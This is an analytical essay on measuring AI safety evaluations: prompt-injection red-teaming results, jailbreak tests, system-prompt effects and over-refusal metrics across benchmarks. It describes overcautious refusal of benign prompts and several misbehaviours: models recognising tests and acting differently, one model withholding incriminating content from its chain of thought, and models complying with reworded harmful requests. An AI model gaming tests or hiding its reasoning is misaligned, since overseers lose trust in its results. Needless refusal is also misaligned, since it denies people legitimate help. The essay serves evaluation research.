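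A comparison is fairer when neither model was used to choose the prompts. OpenAI says only that it chose cases that "our existing models" handled imperfectly, so outsiders can't tell which columns of its tables the selection affects. The selection doesn't guarantee that a new model scores higher, since GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in six of the eight categories in the May card.

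Anthropic published a case in which the size of the bias can be roughly estimated. It concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Anthropic had professional testers develop attacks against Opus 4.6 as it browsed the web, and then tried the same attacks on two other models. The figures are for models without additional safeguards:

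| Model | Role | Test environments with at least one successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Target of the attacks | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not a target | 55.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not a target | 0.7% |

Sonnet 4.6, which the attacks did not target, serves as a control. If it is about as vulnerable as Opus 4.6 in general, then not being targeted accounts for a difference of about 25 points. Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 by 80 points, so most of that lead must have another cause. The 25-point estimate could be too low, because attacks may transfer more easily from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6 than to Mythos Preview. Anthropic warns that the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model.

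One remedy is to create new attacks for each model. Anthropic did this in a separate test of models operating a computer through its screen, using software that adapts its attacks to each model. With thinking turned on and 200 attempts per goal, the software succeeded at least once for 21% of its goals against Mythos Preview and 79% against Opus 4.6. The newer model still had a large advantage, but it no longer looked almost invulnerable, as it had in the earlier test. The different setting and number of attempts may explain part of that change.

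Adding hard prompts can also reveal a real improvement. Anthropic had a set of 49 malicious requests for Claude Code, its coding product, and with safeguards on Opus 4.6 refused 99.6% of them. No later model could do noticeably better. In April, Anthropic added 12 harder cases, and Opus 4.6's refusal rate fell to 83.3%. Anthropic explains that earlier models did not consistently refuse the new requests to create ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. If Opus 4.6 handled the old requests as before, it refused only about 17% of the new ones:

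$$\frac{0.833\times 61-0.996\times 49}{12}\approx 0.17$$

Mythos Preview refused 96.7% of the enlarged set, 13 points more than Opus 4.6. Almost all of that lead comes from the 12 new prompts, but they revealed a real weakness in Opus 4.6 that the old prompts had missed.

### Attackers kept out of training

OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test could favour GPT-6 Astra in two ways, because the attackers aimed their prompts at earlier models and because Astra had met some of those attackers in training. The held-out attacker, which wrote half the prompts, addresses the second problem. Suppose Astra refused 99% of the prompts from familiar attackers but only 80% of those from the held-out one. The 19-point gap would suggest that it had learned to resist particular attackers. If it refused 99% of both, its resistance would have carried over to the unfamiliar one. A pooled score would show this difference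 less clearly, because 99% and 80% average to 89.5%, which could also result from moderate resistance to both.

Holding out an attacker does not reduce the disadvantage to older models, because that attacker's prompts were also aimed at older models. OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test is more useful here because its attackers can search for Astra's own weaknesses. The choice of prompts is therefore a weaker explanation for Astra's better results on that test.

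The pass rate on the adaptive test also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. If it resists each attempt 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, it passes 99% of the time with one attempt but about 60% of the time with fifty ($0.99^{50}\approx0.605$). A tester could therefore raise the rate by allowing fewer attempts. OpenAI addresses this by plotting the rate against the number of attempts.

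### Near-perfect scores on familiar prompts

When a test becomes saturated, developers usually replace it, which ends the series of comparable scores. Anthropic introduced a set of harder single requests with Opus 4.6. By April, all three models in Anthropic's table scored between 99.1% and 99.3% on it. Mythos Preview did better on the harder set (99.1%) than on the standard one (97.8%), mainly because the harder set had no prompts about illegal drugs. Anthropic then retired the harder set and went back to having policy experts refresh the standard prompts.

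Saturated tests still have some use. In another old test, Opus 4.6 refused 149 of 150 malicious coding requests (99.3%), and Anthropic considers the test useful for catching an immediate regression. A sudden drop to 80% would be alarming, but a later model could improve on this score by only one refusal.

A developer may also have trained its model on public prompts or very similar ones, so a high score could reflect familiarity with certain wordings. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested how much wording matters. They took harmful requests from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark and had an AI model reword them in unfamiliar styles while keeping the harmful goal. They gave both versions to 31 recent models. Three other models graded each response by majority vote, and human reviewers handled unclear cases.

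The models gave unsafe responses to 3.8% of the original requests and about 55% of the reworded ones. For non-violent crime, the rate on reworded requests was 66%. By developer, the increase ranged from 14 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 72.5 for those of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The 96% safe-response rate on the original prompts was therefore a poor predictor of how these models respond when the same goals are worded differently. The fine-tuned model in *PSYCHOSAFE* also performed unevenly across benchmarks.

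Galisai and colleagues reasonably conclude that models rely too much on the surface form of a request, but the experiment doesn't show that the models had memorised the original prompts. The rewording also hid the harmful goal and gave the model a demanding task, so a model that had never seen the originals might have failed too. The researchers also built on techniques they had already shown to work, which makes failure more likely, just as choosing prompts from an old model's mistakes does.

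Fresh prompts in the same plain style would be a better test of familiarity. MLCommons keeps half of its prompts secret partly for this reason. If a model did much better on the public half than on the secret half, familiarity would be the likely explanation. To show that familiarity explains a gain between releases, a tester would also need the public and secret scores for both the old and new models. If the rate on secret prompts rose as much as the rate on public ones, familiarity with the public set could not be the cause of the gain.

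### Models that recognise a test

Even fresh prompts may look like a test. A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is being tested, and it may then respond more cautiously than it would to a real person. Let $e$ be the share of test prompts on which the model recognises the test, $S_a$ its safe-response rate when it does, and $S_u$ its rate when it doesn't. The measured rate is

$$S=eS_a+(1-e)S_u$$

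If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate there is close to $S_u$, and the test overstates safety by about $e(S_a-S_u)$. For example, suppose a model responds safely 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time when it doesn't. If the old version recognises 20% of the test prompts and the new version 60%, the score rises from 91.8% to 95.4%, while the rate in ordinary use stays at 90%.

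More capable models are probably better at recognizing tests, so this effect could produce a steady rise in measured safety from release to release. It could also lower measured safety, because a model that treats a conversation as fictional may help with requests it would otherwise refuse. In that case, $S_a$ is lower than $S_u$ and the test understates the model's safety.

Both large developers report signs that their models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic found significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, and reports that the model doesn't always put it into words. In coding tasks, the model's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to reduce that awareness, it communicated differently in those tasks. This is evidence that awareness can affect behaviour, but it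 comes only from coding tasks, so we can't tell from it how much reducing awareness would change a safe-response rate on self-harm or crime.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A model that remarks that a request looks like a test, but responds as it would have anyway, has not distorted its score.

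OpenAI counts these cases by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it responds. This method can miss awareness that the model doesn't write down. It may also become less reliable over time, because OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a newer model mentions tests less often, it may be writing down less of its reasoning.

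Blatant requests are easier both to recognise as tests and to refuse, so comparing responses that mention a test with those that don't would show a difference even if awareness of being tested had no effect on safety. A better method, which Anthropic used for coding, is to keep the prompts fixed, suppress that awareness inside the model, and compare the responses. Researchers would also need to make an unrelated change of similar strength for comparison, since any change to a model's internal activity could alter how often it refuses.

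## One model tested with and without its safeguards

Researchers can measure a safeguard much as Anthropic measured the effect of test awareness, by keeping the prompts fixed and changing one thing. They take a trained model, switch a single layer such as a system prompt or a filter on or off, and run the same test both ways. If $S_{\text{on}}$ and $S_{\text{off}}$ are the two safe-response rates, the effect of the layer is

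$$L=S_{\text{on}}-S_{\text{off}}$$

Both runs use the same model, so only the layer or chance can explain a difference between them. If $L$ is as large as the usual gap between releases, a developer could get an improvement of that size without training a new model.

### The system prompt on claude.ai

Anthropic runs most of its harmful-request tests twice on each model. One run goes through the API, the interface developers use to build products on the model, with no system prompt. Anthropic says that leaving the prompt out of its self-harm tests gives a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. The other run reproduces claude.ai, using a near-final version of its system prompt. Both runs leave out the live monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products.

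These are Anthropic's paired results from September 2026. The margins in the last column treat the two runs as separate samples of conversations.

| Model | Single harmful requests, API → claude.ai | Cut in failures | Self-harm conversations, API → claude.ai | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 91% | 60% → 94% | 34 ± 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 60% | 69% → 90% | 21 ± 13 |
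| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 76% | 63% → 90% | 27 ± 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 85% | 58% → 100% | 42 ± 15 |

With the system prompt, Fable 5.1's harmful responses to single requests fell from about 53 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. Its 34-point gain in self-harm conversations is less precise but too large to be chance. If those conversations came from only five scenarios, as in the earlier example, the margin of error would grow from 16 points to about 26, still well below the gain. The other three models improved too.

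Over-refusal rose only slightly. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests through the API and 0.34% of them on claude.ai. That is about 3 extra refusals per 1,000 harmless requests, compared with 49 fewer harmful responses per 1,000 harmful ones. But harmless questions on sensitive subjects are presumably much more common in real use. If there were more than about 14 of them for every harmful request, the needless refusals caused by the prompt would outnumber the harmful responses it prevented. Some people would still accept that trade, because one harmful response can do far more damage than one refusal.

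The prompt did not help everywhere:

| Fable 5.1 test | API | claude.ai | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, single requests | 99.30% | 100% | +0.7 |
| Disordered eating, single requests | 95.69% | 99.43% | +3.7 |
| Self-harm, conversations | 60% | 94% | +34 |
| Child safety, conversations | 84% | 100% | +16 |
| Elections, conversations | 90% | 88% | −2 |

The gains probably come from the system prompt's content on particular subjects. If any system prompt made the model more careful, or if the model behaved better when it seemed to be inside a real product, election scores should have risen too. Across the four models, the change in those scores ranged from a 4-point fall to a 5-point rise and averaged about zero. Election scores had less room to rise than self-harm scores, but child safety scores started only slightly lower than election scores, and the child safety failures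 disappeared.

Anthropic wrote some of that content after its policy experts noticed in testing that Fable 5.1 sometimes agreed that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions or validated a user's fears about seeking help. Before launch, Anthropic added wording to steer the model away from describing self-harm as effective, and reports that this partly fixed the problem. Anthropic had also relied on prompt updates to deal with most of Fable 5's regressions on self-harm.

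A prompt written around failures in a test will probably help more on that test than with real users. The same company wrote the prompt and the grader's rubric, so the instructions may closely match what the grader rewards. Disordered eating provides clearer evidence because Anthropic added nothing on that subject for this release. The existing instructions still cut Fable 5.1's failures on single requests from 4.3% to 0.6%.

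The strict grading of single requests penalises refusals that go on to give detailed safety advice about drugs. Anthropic reports that the system prompt substantially reduces this pattern, so part of the gain also depends on that strictness.

Filters are a separate layer, and the ones that distinguish Fable from Mythos target misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the successors to the 5.1 models. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its filters and Mythos 5 without them, any difference in their self-harm scores was within the range expected by chance. A safeguard can work against the harm it was built for without changing the rates in another category.

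### The prompt's effect compared with a new release

Without the system prompt, the appropriate response rate in self-harm conversations ranged from 54% for Mythos 5 to 69% for Opus 5. That 15-point spread has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the test cannot reliably rank these releases. The system prompt raised each model's rate by 21 to 42 points. On single requests, the prompt added 2.2 to 4.9 points, while the spread between releases was 2.4 points.

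This comparison favors the system prompt because the models came out within about three months of one another. Differences between models can be larger. In Anthropic's April table, Mythos Preview scored 30 points higher than Opus 4.6 on self-harm conversations with no system prompt, about the same as the average effect of the prompt here. OpenAI's October 2025 update raised GPT-5 Instant's mental health score by 65 points. A system prompt can therefore have as much effect as a large improvement between releases, but its effect is not always the larger of the two.

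The system prompt can also change which of two models scores higher. On single requests, Fable 5.1 scored 1.7 points below Opus 5 through the API and 1.0 point above it on claude.ai. Both differences are larger than their margins of error. A developer whose app has no system prompt would have reason to prefer Opus 5, even though Fable 5.1 gives fewer harmful responses on claude.ai.

Suppose a reader compares Fable 5's API score with Fable 5.1's score on claude.ai, not noticing that the settings differ. The rate appears to rise by 2.6 points, from 96.94% to 99.53%. Splitting the rise into its two parts gives

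$$99.53-96.94=\underbrace{(94.67-96.94)}_{\text{new model: }-2.27}+\underbrace{(99.53-94.67)}_{\text{system prompt: }+4.86}$$

The reader would see failures fall by 85% and credit the new model, although it did worse on its own. Comparing both models on claude.ai would show almost no change, from 99.54% to 99.53%. That comparison may also involve two versions of the prompt, since Anthropic revised it for both launches.

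A company can edit a system prompt at any time without changing the model's version number, and the rates that users experience may change immediately. But the claude.ai prompt is not used in Anthropic's API tests, so a rise in those scores must come from the model, the test or chance.

### More capable models with lower scores

The API scores fit poorly with the view that more capable models are safer. Fable 5.1 outperforms Fable 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests, but without a system prompt it did worse than both Fable 5 and Opus 5 on single harmful requests. In self-harm conversations, it scored 2 points above Fable 5 and 9 below Opus 5, but chance could easily produce differences of that size.

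Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it says is more capable than Opus 5 and matches or beats Fable 5.1 on many tests. Its harmless response rate on single requests was slightly lower than Opus 5's, again mainly because of its results on illegal substances, and its mental health results were comparable. In tests of coding and computer-use agents without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

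These results show that more capability does not guarantee a higher rate, but not that it lowers the rate, since Anthropic also changed the training between models and most of Fable 5.1's deficit came from one subject. More capable models may make better use of a safeguard, because following a subtle instruction takes understanding, but the evidence for this is weak. When Anthropic added the system prompt, failures fell most for the two Fable models, but they fell less for Opus 5 than for Sonnet 5. The comparison also covers only four models, and their prompts may have differed.

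### Apps and APIs tested from outside

Two outside groups have compared consumer apps with APIs, and their conclusions differ. In August 2026, Transluce, which researches AI behaviour, published tests with simulated users in mental health crises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to study how their apps differ from their APIs. Transluce concluded that the models are not generally safer in the apps, except that the apps show resource banners that direct users to outside help.

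Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, found a large difference between app and API responses. In February and March 2026 they tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama on 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. They asked each chatbot every question 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API, for a total of 30,000 responses. An AI classifier then marked a response as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question. Refusals, redirections to crisis services and purely general safety language did not count as direct.

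| Questions | Direct responses, API | Direct responses, app | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.4% | 62.2% | −15.2 |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% | −31.7 |
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% | −20.2 |

Cantor and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.09. The odds of a direct response are the share of direct responses divided by the share of other responses, so a chatbot that responds directly half the time has odds of 1. The ratio compares the app's odds with the API's:

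$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p_{\text{app}}/(1-p_{\text{app}})}{p_{\text{API}}/(1-p_{\text{API}})}$$

The overall percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.48, a much weaker effect than the published 0.09. The published figure comes from a mixed-effects logistic regression, which can allow for some questions drawing direct responses far more often than others. With an odds ratio of 0.09, a question that gets a direct response 50% of the time through the API would get one about 8% of the time in the app. A question that gets one 99% of the time through the API would still get one about 90% of the time in the app. If chatbots nearly always respond directly to many of the questions, the overall percentages will understate the effect on the rest.

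The interval around the ratio is narrow, from 0.08 to 0.10, but it overstates how much we know about suicide questions in general. Asking the same question 100 times gives a precise rate for that question but much less information about questions outside the set of 30.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The studies measured different things. A direct response need not be harmful. Someone who asks how many people die by suicide each year should get a number, and Cantor and colleagues would count that as direct. Their measure is closer to the opposite of a refusal rate than to a harmful-response rate, though the direct-response and harmful-response rates should be closer on very-high-risk questions. Claude's share of direct responses, 78.1%, was the highest of the five chatbots, but this doesn't conflict with the harmless response rates near 100% in Anthropic's own single-request tests.

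Some of the 14 behaviours Transluce scored in conversations are things a good response should do, such as helping the person reach human support. An app that refuses more often would score better on the measure of direct responses but might not improve on these behaviours. Banners are another likely source of disagreement, because Cantor and colleagues count a crisis message shown in place of a response as a redirection, while Transluce treats resource banners as a separate exception. Adding a banner above an unchanged response would not affect either result.

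Anthropic's conversation scoring also makes a modest change look dramatic, because one bad message fails the whole conversation. In the earlier example of twenty independent messages, a 60% pass rate meant that about 2.5% of messages were bad. A 94% pass rate would mean that about 0.3% were bad, since $0.997^{20}\approx0.94$.

The same improvement is 34 points when measured by conversation but only about 2 points when measured by message. The improvement is real, because the model writes roughly an eighth as many bad messages, but a study that scores behaviours separately could find only small changes in most of them.

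The tests also differ in how much room they left for improvement. Transluce found almost no cases of recent models endorsing or facilitating suicide even through the API, so an app could hardly do better on those behaviours. Anthropic's single requests on self-harm also left little room, and the system prompt added less than a point. Cantor and colleagues tested earlier models, with questions that left more room for the apps to differ.

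The simulated users also differed. Anthropic's try to steer the model toward a harmful response. Transluce used 157 user profiles, informed by data on how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude, and designed many of them as difficult edge cases. Instructions that help a model resist pressure may have less effect when users don't apply any.

An app may have its own system prompt, filters, search tools and reasoning settings, and it may run a different version of the model from the API. Outsiders usually can't check all of this, so the gap that Cantor and colleagues measured is the combined effect of all the differences. It reliably shows that API results are a poor guide to what app users see, and vice versa. Unlike Anthropic's comparison, it does not isolate the effect of a safeguard. Transluce's access should have helped it match the models more closely.

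Transluce's conclusion is also general, so it allows for an exception at one company or on one behaviour. Anthropic's system prompt could be one, or its effect could be largely confined to Anthropic's own tests. Other researchers can help settle this, because Transluce has released more than 50,000 transcripts along with its user profiles and rubrics. They could count a conversation as a failure if it contains any of the clearly harmful behaviours, then check whether the apps show an advantage. If they do, the scoring explains much of the disagreement. Otherwise, the simulated users or the match between Anthropic's prompt and its grader are more likely explanations.

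### What a model without safety training could show

Testing a model with and without a system prompt cannot measure the effect of safety training, because both runs use the same trained model. Fable 5.1's 60% without a prompt already includes that effect. Measuring it requires a second version of the model that is identical except that it had no safety training.

Anthropic's helpful-only versions come close to this, and the company sometimes gives outside testers a version without harmlessness training, a version with it, or both. It uses helpful-only versions to find out what a model could do if misused, such as how well it could run a covert influence campaign. But Anthropic ran the self-harm and harmful-request tests in its Fable 5.1 card only on the finished model, so the card has no helpful-only safe-response rate to compare with the 60%. A helpful-only version may also be an imperfect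 baseline, since Anthropic describes the one for Opus 5.5 as having "reduced safety training", which suggests that some remains.

The nearest published comparisons all start from models that already had safety training. Yuan and colleagues compared two kinds of safety training in a matched pair of models, and Barmina and colleagues added more safety training to a finished model. OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 Instant before and after an update, in August and October 2025. None of these comparisons measures the full effect of safety training on responses about self-harm, sexual crime or non-violent crime.

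A full experiment would test both the helpful-only and finished versions with and without the system prompt. The finished Fable 5.1 behaved well in 60% of self-harm conversations without the claude.ai prompt and 94% with it. If the helpful-only version scored 20% and 70%, to use invented figures, safety training would add 40 points without the prompt but only 24 with it. The prompt would add 50 points to the helpful-only version but only 34 to the finished one. Together they would add 74 points, with no single correct way to divide the credit, because each would prevent some of the same failures. If the helpful-only version instead scored 20% with or without the prompt, the prompt would work only in combination with the training, so the 34-point gain could not be credited to the prompt alone.

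## Better judgement or more refusal

A safe-response rate covers only risky requests, so it can rise either because the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or because it refuses more of both. For example, the claude.ai system prompt sharply cut Fable 5.1's harmful responses but also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. To tell better judgement from extra caution, testers need to use both harmful and harmless requests and have a way to combine the results.

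### Discrimination and the threshold for refusing

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell better judgement from more refusal. The hit rate $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The false-alarm rate $F$, or over-refusal rate, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

The theory assumes that the model gives each request an internal score for how harmful it seems. Scores for harmless requests form a bell curve, and scores for harmful ones form a second bell curve of the same width, centred on a higher value. The curves overlap because some harmless requests seem harmful and some harmful ones seem harmless. The model refuses any request whose score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more requests of both kinds, so it can refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones only if the curves move further apart.

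The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures discrimination:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves, is

$$c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

A lower $c$ means a model that refuses more readily. Take two invented models:

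| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests, $H$ | 80% | 90% |
| Refuses harmless requests, $F$ | 5% | 12% |
| $z(H)$ | 0.842 | 1.282 |
| $z(F)$ | −1.645 | −1.175 |
| Discrimination, $d'$ | 2.49 | 2.46 |
| Threshold, $c$ | 0.40 | −0.05 |

If B replaced A, the developer could truthfully say it had halved the share of harmful requests the model fails to refuse. But B is no better than A at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and lowering A's threshold for refusing would have given almost the same result.

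More refusal isn't always a mistake, though. The best threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and how much worse it is to help with one than to refuse a harmless one. If a share $p$ of requests is harmful, and helping with a harmful request costs $k$ times as much as a needless refusal, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

$$c^*=\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p\,k}$$

Suppose $d'$ is 2.49 and $k$ is 100. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the model should refuse about 63% of harmful requests and 1.5% of harmless ones. If one in ten is harmful, it should refuse 99% of harmful requests and 39% of harmless ones.

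OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests, meaning ones with both legitimate and harmful uses, when they come from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. These users should therefore get fewer harmful responses even if the model understands their requests no better than before.

### Youden's J

A simpler measure, Youden's J, is the difference between the two rates:

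$$J=H-F$$

J is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate. Unlike $d'$, it can still be calculated when a rate is 0% or 100%, where $z$ is infinite. But J depends on the threshold for refusing as well as on how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Model B has a higher J than model A (0.78 against 0.75), although A's $d'$ is slightly higher, because J is higher for a given $d'$ when the threshold is near the midpoint.

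*RefusalBench*, a test of refusals on biological research prompts, uses J as its main measure. Nine of the models it tested refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Those nine refused between 3% (xAI's Grok 4.20) and 91% (Moonshot's Kimi K2.6) of benign prompts. A tester who used only the dangerous prompts would have rated them about equally.

On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 77%, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Both models refused essentially all the dangerous prompts, so the fall in J could come from a change in threshold alone. A model with a constant $d'$ of 3.5 would refuse more than 99.8% of dangerous prompts at either threshold, and 75 trials are too few to distinguish two rates that high.

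As a rough check, refusals of the benchmark's borderline prompts should have risen from 91% to about 99% if only the refusal threshold had changed. They rose to 96%, which may reflect slightly poorer judgement. But each tier has only 47 prompts, each run five times, so one or two prompts could account for the gap. Most of the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 looks like extra caution.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

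Both measures depend on the harmless prompts as much as on the model. If the harmless prompts were requests for soup recipes, almost any model would appear to have good judgement, so testers write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

XSTest, which includes questions about killing computer processes, is an early example. Kaiyom and colleagues made it one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety in 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists results for 81 models on the test's 450 prompts and now marks the test as saturated.

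It can still separate some models. The *PSYCHOSAFE* researchers ran XSTest on three versions of Qwen3.5-27B, and their refusal rates give these values:

| Version | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | $d'$ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.46 |
| With safety guidance in a long system prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuned on supportive refusals | 17.0% | 3.6% | 0.84 | 0.13 |

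The system prompt raised refusals of unsafe prompts by almost 20 percentage points, but it raised $d'$ by only 0.15, well inside the margin of error of about 0.4. Most of the extra refusals therefore came from a lower threshold for refusing. The fine-tuned model had a higher threshold than the original and, on these prompts, was probably worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. These comparisons assume that refusing is the right response to every unsafe prompt, which isn't quite true.

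OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts in the full collection. It has one set of harmless but sensitive requests and another of toxic ones. The version on Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page tests 26 models on 150 prompts from each set and uses a program to look for typical refusal phrases. This method takes little computing and is repeatable, but it can misread both safe completions and refusals followed by harmful detail.

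*FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of risks to national security and public safety, has a benign version of every harmful prompt. AI judges mark each response against a rubric written for that prompt. The results include an average risk score, where lower is safer, and an over-refusal score:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 1.9 |
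| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 2.5 |

The last column uses 100 minus the risk score as a rough stand-in for the hit rate, since the risk score measures how harmful the responses were, not how many requests the model refused. On this estimate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally good at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and the large gap in their risk scores came mainly from their different thresholds for refusing. OpenAI's o1 seems to have distinguished them better than both. DeepSeek-R1's figure is unreliable because its over-refusal score is so close to zero. With a score of 1 instead of 0.06, its $d'$ would be about 1.6.

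### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis combines several of these tests in its Safety Index. Four of the five components come from public evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

The company limited the index to harms that almost everyone condemns, and left out subjects such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement. The index includes self-harm, child safety and offensive hacking. The company left non-consensual sexual imagery for a later version.

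The index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same harm type. Its score is a mean of the refusal rate on the harmful requests and the compliance rate on the harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If $w$ is the weight on refusals, and the mean is an ordinary arithmetic one, the score is

$$I=wH+(1-w)(1-F)$$

With equal weights this is $(1+J)/2$, so it ranks models exactly as J does. More weight on refusals favours cautious models. To illustrate, add a model C to the earlier pair. It refuses 97% of harmful requests and 27% of harmless ones, so its $d'$ is also 2.49. The weights here are invented:

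| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 85.0 | B, A, C |
| 2/3 | 85.0 | 89.3 | 89.0 | B, C, A |
| 3/4 | 83.8 | 89.5 | 91.0 | C, B, A |

Model C moves from last to first, although all three models tell harmful requests from harmless ones about equally well. A developer could therefore improve its model's position in a ranking like this one by making the model more cautious, up to a point set by the weight.

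In the FORTRESS results, o1 comes out ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with equal weights, but Claude overtakes it once the harmful prompts carry more than about 69% of the weight. Scale AI ranks models on its FORTRESS leaderboard by risk score alone and shows over-refusal in parentheses, which amounts to giving the harmful prompts 100% of the weight.

Weighting a score towards refusal is defensible because helping someone build a weapon is far worse than refusing a chemistry student. But a higher index score is not by itself evidence of better judgement, so readers also need the two rates behind it.

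### Minimum refusal rates in regulation

A regulator could set separate limits instead of a weighted score. For example, a rule could require models to refuse at least 90% of harmful test questions and at most 10% of harmless ones. Model A would fail on the harmful questions and model B on the harmless ones. Neither could pass by changing its threshold, because passing requires a $d'$ of at least 2.56. The rule would need both limits, because a model could meet the first alone by refusing everything and the second alone by refusing nothing.

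China has a national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), sets out its methods for assessing safety in Annex B, which is labelled "informative", meaning that it gives guidance. The "T" in the standard's code, GB/T 45654, marks the whole document as recommended, not mandatory. Any refusal rate in the annex would therefore be a reference value, not a legal minimum. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are given how fiercely Chinese companies compete.

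A required refusal rate also depends on what the regulator wants models to refuse. CSET notes that an earlier Chinese standard covered widely recognised risks, such as leaks of personal information, but included guidelines on answering questions about China's political system. A model could score well under such rules by avoiding political questions that testers elsewhere would consider harmless.

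### When a safe response is not a refusal

Both $d'$ and J count each response as either a refusal or a non-refusal. Suppose a model refuses 35 of 100 harmful requests, gives safe completions to 60 and helps with 5. It also refuses 2 of 100 harmless requests. If only refusals count as hits, its $d'$ is 1.67 and its J is 0.33, so it looks much worse than model A, even though it helped with 5 harmful requests and A failed to refuse 20.

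Counting safe completions as hits raises $d'$ to 3.70, but it also means a model could get a perfect score without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If it gave everyone the same vague advice, all its responses to harmful requests would be safe, and it would never refuse a harmless one. To catch this, testers have to judge whether the responses to harmless requests are helpful. This produces separate measures of safety and helpfulness, with no single threshold connecting them.

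Current models give many responses of this in-between kind. The clearest evidence comes from *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), a study by the data company Appen. Four models and their successors received the same 726 adversarial prompts, written by 26 professional testers. Half the prompts combined text with an image, and the other half were text-only equivalents. The prompts concerned illegal activity (334), other unethical behaviour (256) and disinformation (136). People who didn't know which model had written a response rated its harmfulness from 1 to 5, producing 82,256 ratings. They also flagged "default refusals", generic responses that declined entirely.

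These are the shares of ratings, calculated from the study's counts:

| Model | Default refusals | Harmful to any degree | Very or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 19.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 26.6% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 10.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 19.1% | 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 62.4% | 37.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 54.9% | 29.2% |
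| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 33.9% | 18.2% |

Default refusals almost disappeared in the newer GPT and Claude models. The annotators who rated these models were still using the default-refusal flag, since they applied it to Qwen Omni more often than the earlier group had applied it to Qwen VL Plus.

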